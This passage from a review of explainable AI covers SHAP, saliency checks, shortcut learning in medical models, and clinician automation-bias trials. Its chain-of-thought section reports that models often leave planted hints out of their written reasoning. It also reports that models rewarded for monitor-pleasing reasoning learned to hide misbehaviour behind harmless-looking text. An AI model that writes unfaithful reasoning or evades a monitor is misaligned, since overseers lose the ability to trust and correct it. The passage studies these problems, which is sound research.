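where φᵢ is the attribution for feature i, v(S) is the average score when the software knows only the features in the set S, and the sum covers every set that leaves out i. Twenty features can form more than a million sets, so the software usually works from a sample. For models built from decision trees, a faster method gives exact values.

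The two attributions add up to 60 but don't show that the features work together. An auditor might subtract the recipient's 25 points from the score of 75 and expect the same payment to a known recipient to score 50. If a fifth of all payments go to new recipients, the model would give it 25, because the table lists 35 for the amount alone and 0.2 × 75 + 0.8 × 25 = 35.

### Scrambling the model

A plausible heatmap, such as one that marks the bird in a photograph, might look the same whatever the model had learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this by replacing the network's learned numbers with random ones, layer by layer from the output back towards the image, and recomputing the heatmaps at each step. A heatmap that reflects what the model learned should change as those numbers are replaced.

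Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed because its heatmaps hardly changed even when the whole network was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The positive and negative values were soon unrelated to the original ones, but a viewer could still make out the bird.

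In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. The network's accuracy on new images was no better than chance, but guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the network's answer.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes the test depends on the task. Guided backpropagation passed when each image held several objects and only one determined the label. A method's failure on one kind of image therefore doesn't rule it out for all others. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a newer type of image model, whose heatmaps changed greatly when the researchers scrambled the network. But passing shows only that a heatmap depends on the model in some way. The heatmap can still miss the feature that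 decided the answer.

### Planting a fault

A stricter test is to give a model a known fault and look for it in the explanation. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did this with a model that sorts hand X-rays into five age groups. They pasted a hospital's tag onto every training image in the pre-puberty group, so that the model could learn to recognise the tag instead of the bones. They counted a model as faulty if adding the tag to images from other groups made the model classify more than 85% of them as pre-puberty. Other models learned to rely on a striped pattern or a blurred background.

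When an image contained the tag, the heatmaps marked it fairly well. Their similarity to an ideal heatmap that marked only the tag ranged from 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the method, where 1 means identical and two random images score close to 0. But someone who did not suspect the tag might look only at images without one, and the heatmaps for those images did not clearly reveal the fault. For three of the four methods, they differed noticeably from the heatmaps of a sound model, but a hospital has no sound copy of the model for comparison. The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone who knew about it.

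The heatmaps also gave false alarms. When the researchers added the tag to images for a sound model that ignored it, the heatmaps still highlighted the tag. Their similarity to the ideal heatmap for a faulty model ranged from 0.46 to 0.61. A highlighted tag is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the model is faulty.

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, how strongly they would recommend a model that identifies dog breeds. On a scale from 1 to 5, the median rating of a faulty model was 4 without explanations and 3 with each of three kinds of explanation: heatmaps, a list of the most influential training images, and scores for how much the model relied on concepts such as stripes. The list of training images lowered the rating of a sound model just as much, so it may only have made people more suspicious in general. When the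 researchers warned people about possible false cues, the median for a faulty model fell to 2 with concept scores and stayed at 3 with the other two kinds. Concept scores need such a warning anyway, because someone has to name the concept before the software can test for it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this task and argues that some may reveal cues that nobody knew about in advance.

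### COVID-19 models that relied on the markings

In practice nobody plants the fault or knows where it is. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined a kind of model that many research groups published early in the pandemic. These models were trained on X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source and of other patients from another. Any consistent difference between the sources, such as the style of the letter marking the patient's left or right side, therefore distinguished the COVID-19 patients from the others.

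DeGrave and colleagues trained models in the same way. They used 408 positive images, many of them cut from figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 negative images from one US hospital. The models did well on new images from the same sources but lost half their performance on images from a region of Spain.

To find out why, the researchers made heatmaps with a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baseline images. The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted side markers, arrows and the edges of the image. The researchers then edited images to test whether these features affected the model's output. When they swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative image, the model's odds of COVID-19 for the negative image rose about a millionfold, a larger increase than nearly all of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size produced. Moving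 a patient's shoulders to the top corners of an image also raised the odds.

This is strong evidence that heatmaps can help experts find a real fault. But DeGrave and colleagues had reason to suspect their data, had already seen performance fall, and ran experiments that confirmed what the heatmaps suggested. A radiologist who sees one heatmap beside one X-ray has none of these advantages.

The study also found a limit to validation, which Ghassemi and colleagues recommend in place of explanations. In both datasets, patients with COVID-19 were positioned differently from those without it, so a model could rely on positioning and still do well in Spain. Some of the performance retained in Spain may therefore also have come from shortcuts.

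Later work found similar problems. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, heatmaps consistently marked relevant parts of the lungs and heart, but also monitor wires, tubes and annotations. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) showed that an image's overall contrast and sharpness can act as shortcuts too. A heatmap shows which parts of an image a model is sensitive to, so it is poorly suited to revealing a shortcut that spans the whole image.

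*Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) reports that all seven heatmap methods in an earlier chest X-ray benchmark did significantly worse than radiologists. That result is hard to interpret because a faithful heatmap will also differ from a radiologist's marks if the model relies on the wrong region, and in that case the difference is useful information.

### When explanations disagree

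Two methods can explain the same output differently. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that correctly predicted a hospital patient would deteriorate. One method's top factor was the vital sign that set off the alarm, but the other method's three factors did not include it. The first explanation looks better to a clinician, but the match does not prove that the model relied on that sign.

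Such conflicts are common. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four datasets, in which the median rank correlation was below 0.5 between methods that people often treat as interchangeable. (A rank correlation is 1 when two methods put the features in the same order and about 0 when their orders are unrelated.)

The methods disagree partly because they calculate different things. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement to how each method fills in missing features and how it shares out the effects of features that work together. In the fraud example, the software filled in the missing recipient from all payments, 20% of which went to new recipients. If it used only payments of about £9,000, and 5% of those went to new recipients, the average score for the amount alone would fall from 35 to 27.5, changing the attributions. Neither calculation is wrong,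 so *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends checking that two methods explain the same output, fill in missing features the same way and approximate accurately enough before treating a difference as a real disagreement.

Agreement between explanation methods is somewhat reassuring. *XALIGN* (2026), which compares two forms of SHAP with LIME, treats it as evidence that an explanation does not come from a quirk of one method. But agreement does not show that the model has learned something true. If a model relies heavily on a hospital tag, several good methods should all highlight it.

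Explanations can also differ because the models differ. For a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times its value minus its average. Suppose a linear fraud model adds 50 points for a new recipient and 2.5 points for each £1,000. If the average payment is £1,000 and a fifth of payments go to new recipients, the £9,000 payment gets 50 × 0.8 = 40 points for the recipient and 2.5 × 8 = 20 for the amount. Added to the same average score of 15, these again give 75, but the recipient now contributes more than the amount, the reverse of the earlier model.

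*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared the SHAP rankings of models that gave the same predictions. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets, the rankings had a correlation below 0.5. Models of the same type mostly agreed, but tree-based models often disagreed with linear ones. Predictions counted as the same if they gave the same category, such as fraud or no fraud, so the underlying scores could still differ, which may account for some of the disagreement. Each explanation may also be faithful to its own model. SHAP can show an auditor which features a model used, but not whether they are the best reasons to suspect a payment.

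### A shortcut in simulated payments

*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (Sharma, 2026) provides a financial example, although it concerns fraud in simulated mobile payments, not an audit. The dataset has about 6.4 million payments, of which 8,213 are fraudulent. Sharma measured performance by average precision, which measures how well a model ranks frauds above legitimate payments. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one about 0.001 on these data.

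An early model had a suspiciously high average precision of 0.998. One of its inputs was the difference between the amount sent and the fall in the sender's balance. This difference was less than one unit of currency in 99.45% of the frauds but in only 21.3% of the legitimate payments. Real fraud is unlikely to follow such a pattern, and Sharma attributes it to the simulator. Even with that input removed, a tree-based model could derive the difference from the amount and the balances. Sharma therefore also removed both of the sender's balance fields, and average precision fell to 0.768.

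The high score, not an explanation, led Sharma to the fault. SHAP would probably have ranked the balance input near the top, but an auditor might have found that reassuring, since balances are a natural place to look for fraud.

Sharma also tested whether a language model agent could improve on the corrected system's uncertain decisions. The agent could look up the payment, the classifier's score and largest SHAP values, the links between accounts, and the most similar known cases, and then gave a verdict with a written rationale. Of 60 payments, half of them fraudulent, the agent judged 39 correctly (65.0%), while the classifier alone judged 43 correctly (71.7%).

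The agent disagreed with the classifier in eight cases, correcting two errors and introducing six, each with a coherent rationale. It overturned 2 of the classifier's 17 wrong decisions (12%) and 6 of its 43 right ones (14%). Because the classifier was right more often than wrong, the agent would have had to be more than 2.5 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one to improve the results. Eight disagreements are too few to show that the agent is reliably worse, and the language model, Llama 3.3 70B, is no longer among the strongest. But these cases don't support the idea that a convincing rationale indicates a good decision.

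In one of these cases, the classifier gave a fraudulent withdrawal a 67.7% probability of fraud, and the two largest SHAP values also indicated fraud. The agent called the classifier's score its strongest evidence but judged the withdrawal legitimate because it was more similar to the closest known legitimate case than to the closest known fraud. Sharma found the same reasoning in all eight disagreements. Someone reading a single rationale could easily have accepted it, but reading all eight exposed a systematic error that a developer could try to correct.

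### Is written reasoning faithful?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, a practice called chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that this text often does not report the real causes of the answer. When researchers planted a hint in the question, two models from early 2025 acknowledged using it only about 25% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 39% (DeepSeek-R1) of the time. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports a rate of under 20% for the same experiments.

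Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without hints. Barez and colleagues describe how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Measurements inside the network showed it combining ordinary addition with something like a memorised table of approximate sums, but when asked how it did the sum, it described the carrying method taught in school. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) changed details of questions to test whether the answers changed as the explanations implied. It found further cases of unfaithful reasoning, including some in which the reasoning left out important parts of the decision.

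Besides planting hints, Afolabi and colleagues tested the models' reasoning on medical questions by having them quote the part of the question behind each step, then blacking out one quotation at a time. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. Most steps may therefore have been unnecessary, but *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that the test cannot distinguish an unnecessary step from one that repeats information found elsewhere. A doctor who had found five signs of pneumonia in a patient would also keep the diagnosis if one of them were removed. Afolabi and colleagues add that removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right answers wrong, but each model had only 8 to 14 wrong answers to correct.

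Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the hint tests. They argue that reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete without being false, since no short text can describe everything a network does. When they replaced reasoning that had failed the hint test with three dots, the answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings, so the reasoning had affected the answer. They also had small models answer the same question many times. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model had an almost 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. When the hint was hidden in the formatting or in data attached to the question, extra attempts made little difference.

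This objection matters for judging language models but is less useful to the user. A doctor normally sees one rationale, not sixteen. If a misleading note in the patient's record swayed the answer and the rationale doesn't mention it, the doctor misses the fault whether the rationale is false or only incomplete.

Work cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) suggests that a model's written reasoning is more faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* also finds that the effect of written reasoning on the answer depends on the difficulty of the task. If so, written reasoning may be least informative in routine cases, which a model could answer without it.

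Training has only partly helped. Barez and colleagues cite a study in which DeepSeek-R1, trained to reason at length, mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for the earlier DeepSeek-V3. But when experiments rewarded models for reasoning that looked harmless to a monitor, the models learned to write such reasoning while still misbehaving. Most of this evidence comes from models released between 2023 and 2025, and newer ones may do better or worse.

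Developers of medical tools often treat a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, as a true account of how it reached its answer. Barez and colleagues classified 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 that used chain of thought. In 14 of the 35 medical papers and 3 of the 13 on law and finance, the method or the case for safety depended on the reasoning being faithful.

### Repairing the model

The most obvious way to repair a systematic error is the one Sharma used, which is to remove the feature that causes it, along with anything from which the model could reconstruct that feature, and retrain the model. This may also remove useful information, since a sender's balance might help to detect real fraud even though it was misleading in the simulation.

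Developers can edit an additive model, such as the readable pneumonia model, without retraining it. They can redraw one curve and know exactly how much each patient's total will change. In *Interpretability, Then What?*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) present GAM Changer, a tool that lets people do this by dragging parts of a graph. They report that doctors had begun to use it to examine and fix models that predict the risk of pneumonia and sepsis, and that seven data scientists found it easy to use. This shows that experts can make such edits, but not that patients fared better afterwards.

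Image models have no such curves. Instead, a person can mark the regions that should not matter, and the developer can retrain the model with a penalty for relying on them:

loss = prediction error + λ Σ (∂S/∂xᵢ)²

The sum covers only the marked pixels, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. During training, the model can lower its loss by becoming less sensitive to those pixels. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) introduced a penalty of this kind. *Interpretations Are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2020) applied a related one to skin photographs, where coloured patches appeared only beside harmless lesions, and reported better detection of cancer. The method needs someone who already knows which regions are misleading. It also cannot easily remove a shortcut such as contrast, which has no region to mark.

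A concept bottleneck model lets experts correct its intermediate findings. To grade arthritis in a knee X-ray, for example, it first estimates whether the image shows features such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint, then calculates the grade from those findings alone. Suppose the calculation adds one grade for bone spurs and two for a narrowed joint. If the model reports both but the doctor sees no spurs, the doctor can correct that finding, and the grade falls from 3 to 2. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) found in *Concept Bottleneck Models* that such models were about as accurate as ordinary ones on knee X-rays and bird photographs, and that correcting the findings improved accuracy substantially. The corrections came from the datasets' own labels, so the gain shows what near-perfect corrections could achieve, which may be more than a busy doctor would.

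A developer can check any of these repairs by repeating the kind of test that exposed the fault. For instance, swapping the side markers should barely change the output of a retrained COVID-19 model. The check requires access to the model and a supply of test images, and most repairs also require the training data and permission to release a new version. A developer or a central team at a hospital or audit firm may have all of these, but the clinician or auditor using the tool rarely does.

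Correcting a finding in a concept bottleneck model is the exception, because a doctor could do it during ordinary work if the software allowed it. But the correction only overrides the grade for one patient, and the model will make the same mistake on the next similar X-ray unless someone collects the corrections and retrains it on them.

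## Experiments that give clinicians wrong advice

Someone has to notice that a model's output is wrong before anyone can repair the model, and in a hospital that is often the clinician who receives the output. To test how well clinicians notice these errors, researchers deliberately give them wrong advice and measure how it affects their decisions.

### How the experiments work

Researchers choose cases with a known answer and attach a model's advice to each. For some cases they change the advice so that it points to a wrong diagnosis, or they pick cases the model actually got wrong. In many of these experiments, they choose at random which participants see the errors and have the answers scored by assessors who don't know who was in which group. Because the groups are random, a clear difference between them is probably due to the errors rather than to differences in skill.

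The meaning of that effect depends on the comparison group. If the other group received correct advice, the difference between the groups combines the harm from wrong advice with the benefit of correct advice. A doctor who ignored a wrong suggestion and answered unaided could still score below a colleague who received a correct one. Separating the harm from the benefit requires a comparison with unaided work.

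These experiments cannot show how often models err in practice, because the researchers choose the error rate.

### The Lahore trial

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes (short written descriptions of patients). Each vignette came with a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o, which the physicians could consult or ignore. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

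Physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those with altered advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the single most likely diagnosis, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%, with an adjusted gap of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6). According to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial, about 70% of the participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

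These averages probably understate how much a wrong recommendation harmed the performance of a physician who read it. If they cover all six vignettes and the advice made no difference in the three where it was sound, a 14-point loss overall means a loss of about 28 points in the three where it was flawed. Physicians who never opened the advice could not have been misled by it, so the loss was probably larger among those who did.

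But the trial had no unaided group, so part of the gap may reflect the lack of correct advice rather than harm from wrong advice. Other work suggests that wrong advice does harm too. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice made accuracy significantly lower than it was without AI. The review also reports that right advice made a correct decision ten times as likely. That figure presumably refers to the odds, since a probability above 10% cannot rise tenfold.

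The 14-point gap in "reasoning" is largely the gap in top diagnoses counted again, so it shows little about whether the physicians weighed the evidence worse. MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's entry in a US registry, gives 18 points for the best top diagnosis and 1 point for each correct supporting or opposing finding. An earlier plan, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gave the top diagnosis only 2 points. If a physician lists three diagnoses with one finding for and one against each, the top diagnosis makes up 18 of 30 points under the later scheme, compared with 2 of 23 under the earlier one.

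### Does experience protect?

In the best-known earlier experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues in 2023, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw a suggested category for each mammogram and believed it came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the experiment in detail.

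| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right, so a hospital that checked only those cases would not have seen how much less the junior readers could do without the tool. Even the most experienced readers were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. This comparison is also between wrong and right advice, not between wrong advice and unaided reading.

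A later experiment used a commercial product's real mistakes and did measure how radiologists performed without the software. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists searched 20 brain scans for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst. Each radiologist read every scan once with the software and once without, at least four weeks apart. On half the scans, the software had marked at least one harmless vessel as an aneurysm.

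The three trainees rated 19 of 30 of these harmless spots as certainly clear without the software, but only 7 of 30 with it. They also recommended a follow-up MRI scan 21 times with the software, compared with 9 times without it. The three very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as certainly clear both times. But the trainees also gained the most from the software, finding all of the aneurysms with it and 69% without it. Across all nine readers, detection rose from 88% to 97%, and the share of patients correctly cleared stayed at 79%.

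The experiment focused on false alarms, so it gives little evidence about aneurysms that the software misses. Missed aneurysms may be the greater danger, because many readers assumed the developer had tuned the software to miss very little.

In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025), eight pathologists graded 115 slides of tissue from the larynx with and without a model that gave a diagnosis and a confidence score. They recognised invasive cancer in 88.8% of the readings where it was present when they had the model, and in 82.7% when they didn't. That is about 35 missed cancers in 312 readings instead of 54.

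In 19 of the 35, the model had missed the cancer too. In 14 of those 19, the pathologist had also missed it when reading alone, so not all 19 should be counted as over-reliance. In the other 5, the pathologist had recognised the cancer when reading alone but missed it when using the model. The model had given low confidence scores on all of these slides, but the less experienced pathologists still followed it. The opposite mistake was more common. In 15 readings, the model correctly reported cancer, usually with high confidence, but the pathologist chose a less serious diagnosis.

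Clinicians catch many AI errors. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, a majority of the radiologists disagreed with the AI in 86 instances and was right in 76. But a majority is more reliable than a single reader, and usually only one or two people read a hospital scan.

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments in which physicians kept trusting an AI's classifications even though evidence about how well a treatment worked contradicted them. In the second experiment, the treatment had no effect, and the physicians did not notice. These results suggest that clinicians who see how patients progress may not use that information to correct a model.

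### Good advice that brought little benefit

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomised 50 US physicians to use either their normal resources, such as medical reference sites, or those resources plus GPT-4. They did not insert errors into GPT-4's advice. Each physician had an hour for up to six vignettes based on real patients. The cases had never been public, so the model could not have seen them in training.

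The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an estimated difference of 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% on the same cases. All 22 physicians whose transcripts survived had used the tool.

The trial doesn't establish under-reliance, though its result is often read that way. Goh and colleagues refined their own prompt over several rounds, whereas the physicians wrote theirs while being timed and may have received worse answers. In Lahore, by contrast, the recommendation came ready-made. The score also rewarded listing findings for and against three diagnoses, which a language model can do thoroughly in seconds. The model's 92% comes from only three runs through six cases, so its estimated 16-point lead over the physicians without GPT-4 could be anywhere from 2 to 30 points.

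The trial shows that giving doctors a model that outscores them may not raise their scores much. To find out why, researchers need to know what each doctor thought before seeing the advice.

### How radiologists weigh a model's estimate

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, collected this information from some of the 227 professional radiologists in their experiment. The radiologists estimated the probability of various findings on chest X-rays, sometimes with a model's probabilities and sometimes without. Some read the same patients both ways. The researchers judged the answers against the combined opinion of five chest specialists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test.

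The model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its estimates moved the radiologists' own estimates noticeably closer to the model's, but did not improve their accuracy on average, because gains in some cases were offset by losses in others. Accuracy rose when the model was confident that a finding was absent and fell when the model was uncertain. It also rose for radiologists who had been unsure on their own, and fell for those who had been confident on their own that nothing was there.

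Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people combine two pieces of evidence:

log(final odds) = b × log(AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds)

The odds are the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The AI's evidence is how many times more likely its output is when the finding is present than when it is absent. An ideal reader would give a weight of 1 to both their own odds and the AI's evidence, counting only what the AI adds to their own reading. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.88 for their own odds and 0.26 for the AI's evidence.

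Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a finding at 20%, which is odds of 0.25, and the AI's output is nine times as likely when the finding is present as when it is absent. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the odds should rise to 2.25, a probability of 69%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist's probability rises only to about 34%.

Underweighting alone would have left the model slightly helpful and never harmful. But the radiologists also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray, so they could give the model too little weight in general and still follow it in the wrong direction on a particular scan. For example, a faint shadow might make a radiologist slightly suspicious and also lead the model to estimate 30%. The radiologist may then count the estimate as a second reason for suspicion, although it mostly reflects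 the same shadow. When the model's estimate was between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their own, whereas an ideal reader would have lowered it.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training can correct these mistakes, hospitals would usually do better to give each case either to the model or to an unaided radiologist. Perfectly combining the model's prediction with the radiologist's own judgment would still be more accurate than using the model alone, so the radiologists had useful information to add. Some of it came from the patient's history, which the model was not given and which improved the radiologists' accuracy.

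Individual radiologists varied widely, and 48% of them improved with the model. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) found that neither years of experience, nor subspecialty, nor familiarity with AI reliably predicted who among 140 radiologists would benefit. Whether the model was right mattered much more. Inaccurate predictions made the radiologists worse overall and on half of the individual conditions. These results do not independently confirm those of Agarwal and colleagues, because the data came from an earlier version of that work, as Harvard Medical School's *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists’ Performance?* explains.

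The finding about experience seems to conflict with the mammography and aneurysm experiments. One likely reason is that Kim and colleagues compared specialists with trainees who had less than a year in the field, a much larger gap in experience than exists between most working radiologists. Their groups also had only three readers each. Experience probably helps when the gap is that large, but a hospital cannot rely on it to predict which qualified radiologists a model will mislead. Agarwal and colleagues cite later work in which the radiologists who gained most were those who were best at judging their own accuracy.

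### Would the same happen in a hospital?

These experiments have small samples of doctors, but testing too few errors can be a greater weakness. The Lahore trial was designed to detect an 8-point gap with 50 physicians, so the 14-point gap it found with 44 is unlikely to be chance. But its conclusions rest on only three flawed recommendations, and three different ones might have fooled far more physicians, or hardly any.

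The errors may also be unrealistic. The Lahore researchers meant theirs to be subtle but recognisable to a trained doctor, whereas a real model's mistakes may not be recognisable at all. Experiments with real errors found effects in the same direction as those with invented ones, but the effects were smaller or limited to less experienced readers.

Participants' mistakes also could not harm a patient. Yet the radiologists in the study by Agarwal and colleagues were about as accurate as those who had first read the same X-rays in a hospital, and offering some of them a $120 bonus for accuracy did not significantly change the model's effect. Real consequences could even increase reliance. Two of the radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel obliged, for legal reasons, to follow up whatever the software marked, even when they doubted it.

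*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* provides some reassuring evidence from real consultations. In its randomised trial, physicians who had the chatbot's help wrote notes almost indistinguishable from those of physicians who did not. The researchers take this as evidence that the physicians did not simply adopt the chatbot's content. It is weaker evidence about how physicians handle the chatbot's errors, since physicians who ignored it altogether would produce the same result.

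The most serious objection to these experiments is their high error rates. Half of the recommendations given to one Lahore group were deliberately wrong, as were 30% of the later mammogram suggestions. Few hospitals would keep a tool that erred so often. Alarms for rare conditions are an exception, because most of them can be false even when the software is right about most patients. For example, about 2% of people have a brain aneurysm. If software detected 95% of aneurysms and wrongly flagged 10% of healthy patients, it would be right about 90% of patients overall, but among 1,000 patients it would raise 19 true alarms and 98 false ones.

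For other tools, lower error rates make harm less frequent but may also make each error harder to catch. A physician who has seen 200 good recommendations in a row has much less reason to be careful than one who has seen three bad ones in an hour.

### How the share of wrong advice changes the result

If e is the share of advice that is wrong, then

overall accuracy = (1 − e) × accuracy with right advice + e × accuracy with wrong advice

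Applied to the mammography results, this gives the accuracy each group would reach with a better tool if its readers still reacted to wrong suggestions as they did in the experiment.

| Share of wrong suggestions | Inexperienced readers | Very experienced readers |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 61.7% | 71.3% |
| 10% | 73.7% | 78.6% |
| 5% | 76.7% | 80.5% |
| 1% | 79.1% | 81.9% |

Whether the tool helps depends on how well the readers would have done alone, which the experiment did not measure. If inexperienced readers would have got 70% right alone, the tool would help them as long as fewer than about 16% of its suggestions were wrong. If very experienced readers would have got 78% right, the threshold would be about 12%. Theirs is lower because they have less to gain from right suggestions, even though wrong ones mislead them less often.

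Radiologists made a large net gain in accuracy in a study where the language model's errors were its own rather than planted by researchers. In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation from brain MRI*, they changed their diagnosis in 128 of 500 cases after help from DeepSeek-R1, and 104 of the changes were right. If the other 24 changes replaced right diagnoses with wrong ones, accuracy rose from 77% to 93%. An experiment using only cases like those 24 would have found severe automation bias in the same radiologists.

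Following the model can also improve a reader's accuracy when the two disagree. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study from Singapore, found that the AI was right in 67% of its disagreements with junior residents, 63% of those with senior residents and 55% of those with consultants. Junior residents who always deferred to the AI would have been right more often, but in 97 of 838 disagreements they would have wrongly cleared a patient who had cancer. These figures count each reading of the same patient separately.

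Models have improved a great deal since most of these experiments. Goh and colleagues tested GPT-4 in late 2023, and Agarwal and colleagues used a chest X-ray model from 2019. A newer trial in Lahore, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, used ChatGPT-5.1, but the researchers again inserted the errors themselves, to test warnings against them. In August 2026, an essay in the medical journal JAMA argued that where AI alone consistently outperforms people alone, it also outperforms people working with AI. According to Medical Economics, the essay cites studies in which AI outperformed physicians in simulated examinations and on complex cases.

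How clinicians receive the advice still matters. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that later trials in which physicians had training in AI, or the model was part of a collaborative workflow, found larger benefits than Goh and colleagues did.

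## Experiments that show clinicians the model's reasons

To measure an explanation's effect, researchers need to compare clinicians who see only a model's prediction with clinicians who see the same prediction and an explanation. If the comparison group instead works without the model, researchers cannot separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the prediction.

Many studies don't include a condition in which clinicians see the model's predictions without explanations. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, 20 physicians judged whether treatment would control patients' lung cancer, first alone and then with a model's predictions and SHAP values. Their sensitivity, the share of patients with controlled disease whom they identified, rose from 72% to 87%, but the SHAP values may have contributed nothing to this gain. *Which explainable AI methods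 in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), a review of 51 studies, describes an experiment that added predictions and explanations in separate steps. The 35 neurosurgeons in it judged 82.5% of brain scans correctly on their own, 87.7% with an AI's predictions and 88.5% with heatmaps as well. The 0.8-point gain from adding heatmaps was not significant, but without the prediction-only step, readers might have credited the heatmaps with the full 6-point gain.

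Measuring trust alone doesn't show whether explanations make clinicians' diagnoses more accurate. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), explanations resembling those of human experts raised clinicians' trust in the system and confidence in their own diagnoses, but not their accuracy.

### Heatmaps over a biased model

A 2023 experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, published in JAMA, tested whether explanations help clinicians catch a faulty model. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

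The clinicians first assessed two patients without AI, which gave a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. They then assessed six with a model's ratings of the three diagnoses, and a randomly chosen half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the X-rays. The model was a standard one for three of the six patients and a deliberately biased one for the other three. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmaps for biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in these older patients.

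| Model | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

At these rates, the model without heatmaps would do more harm than good if the bias affected more than about a fifth of patients.

With the biased model, clinicians who saw heatmaps did an estimated 2.3 points better than those who did not, but the difference was not significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heatmaps could therefore have prevented nearly two-thirds of the loss or made it slightly worse. The experiment is good evidence that they did not fully protect clinicians, but it is weaker evidence that they had no effect. The gain with the standard model was similar, at 1.5 points, so there is little sign that the heatmaps helped clinicians recognise the bias in particular.

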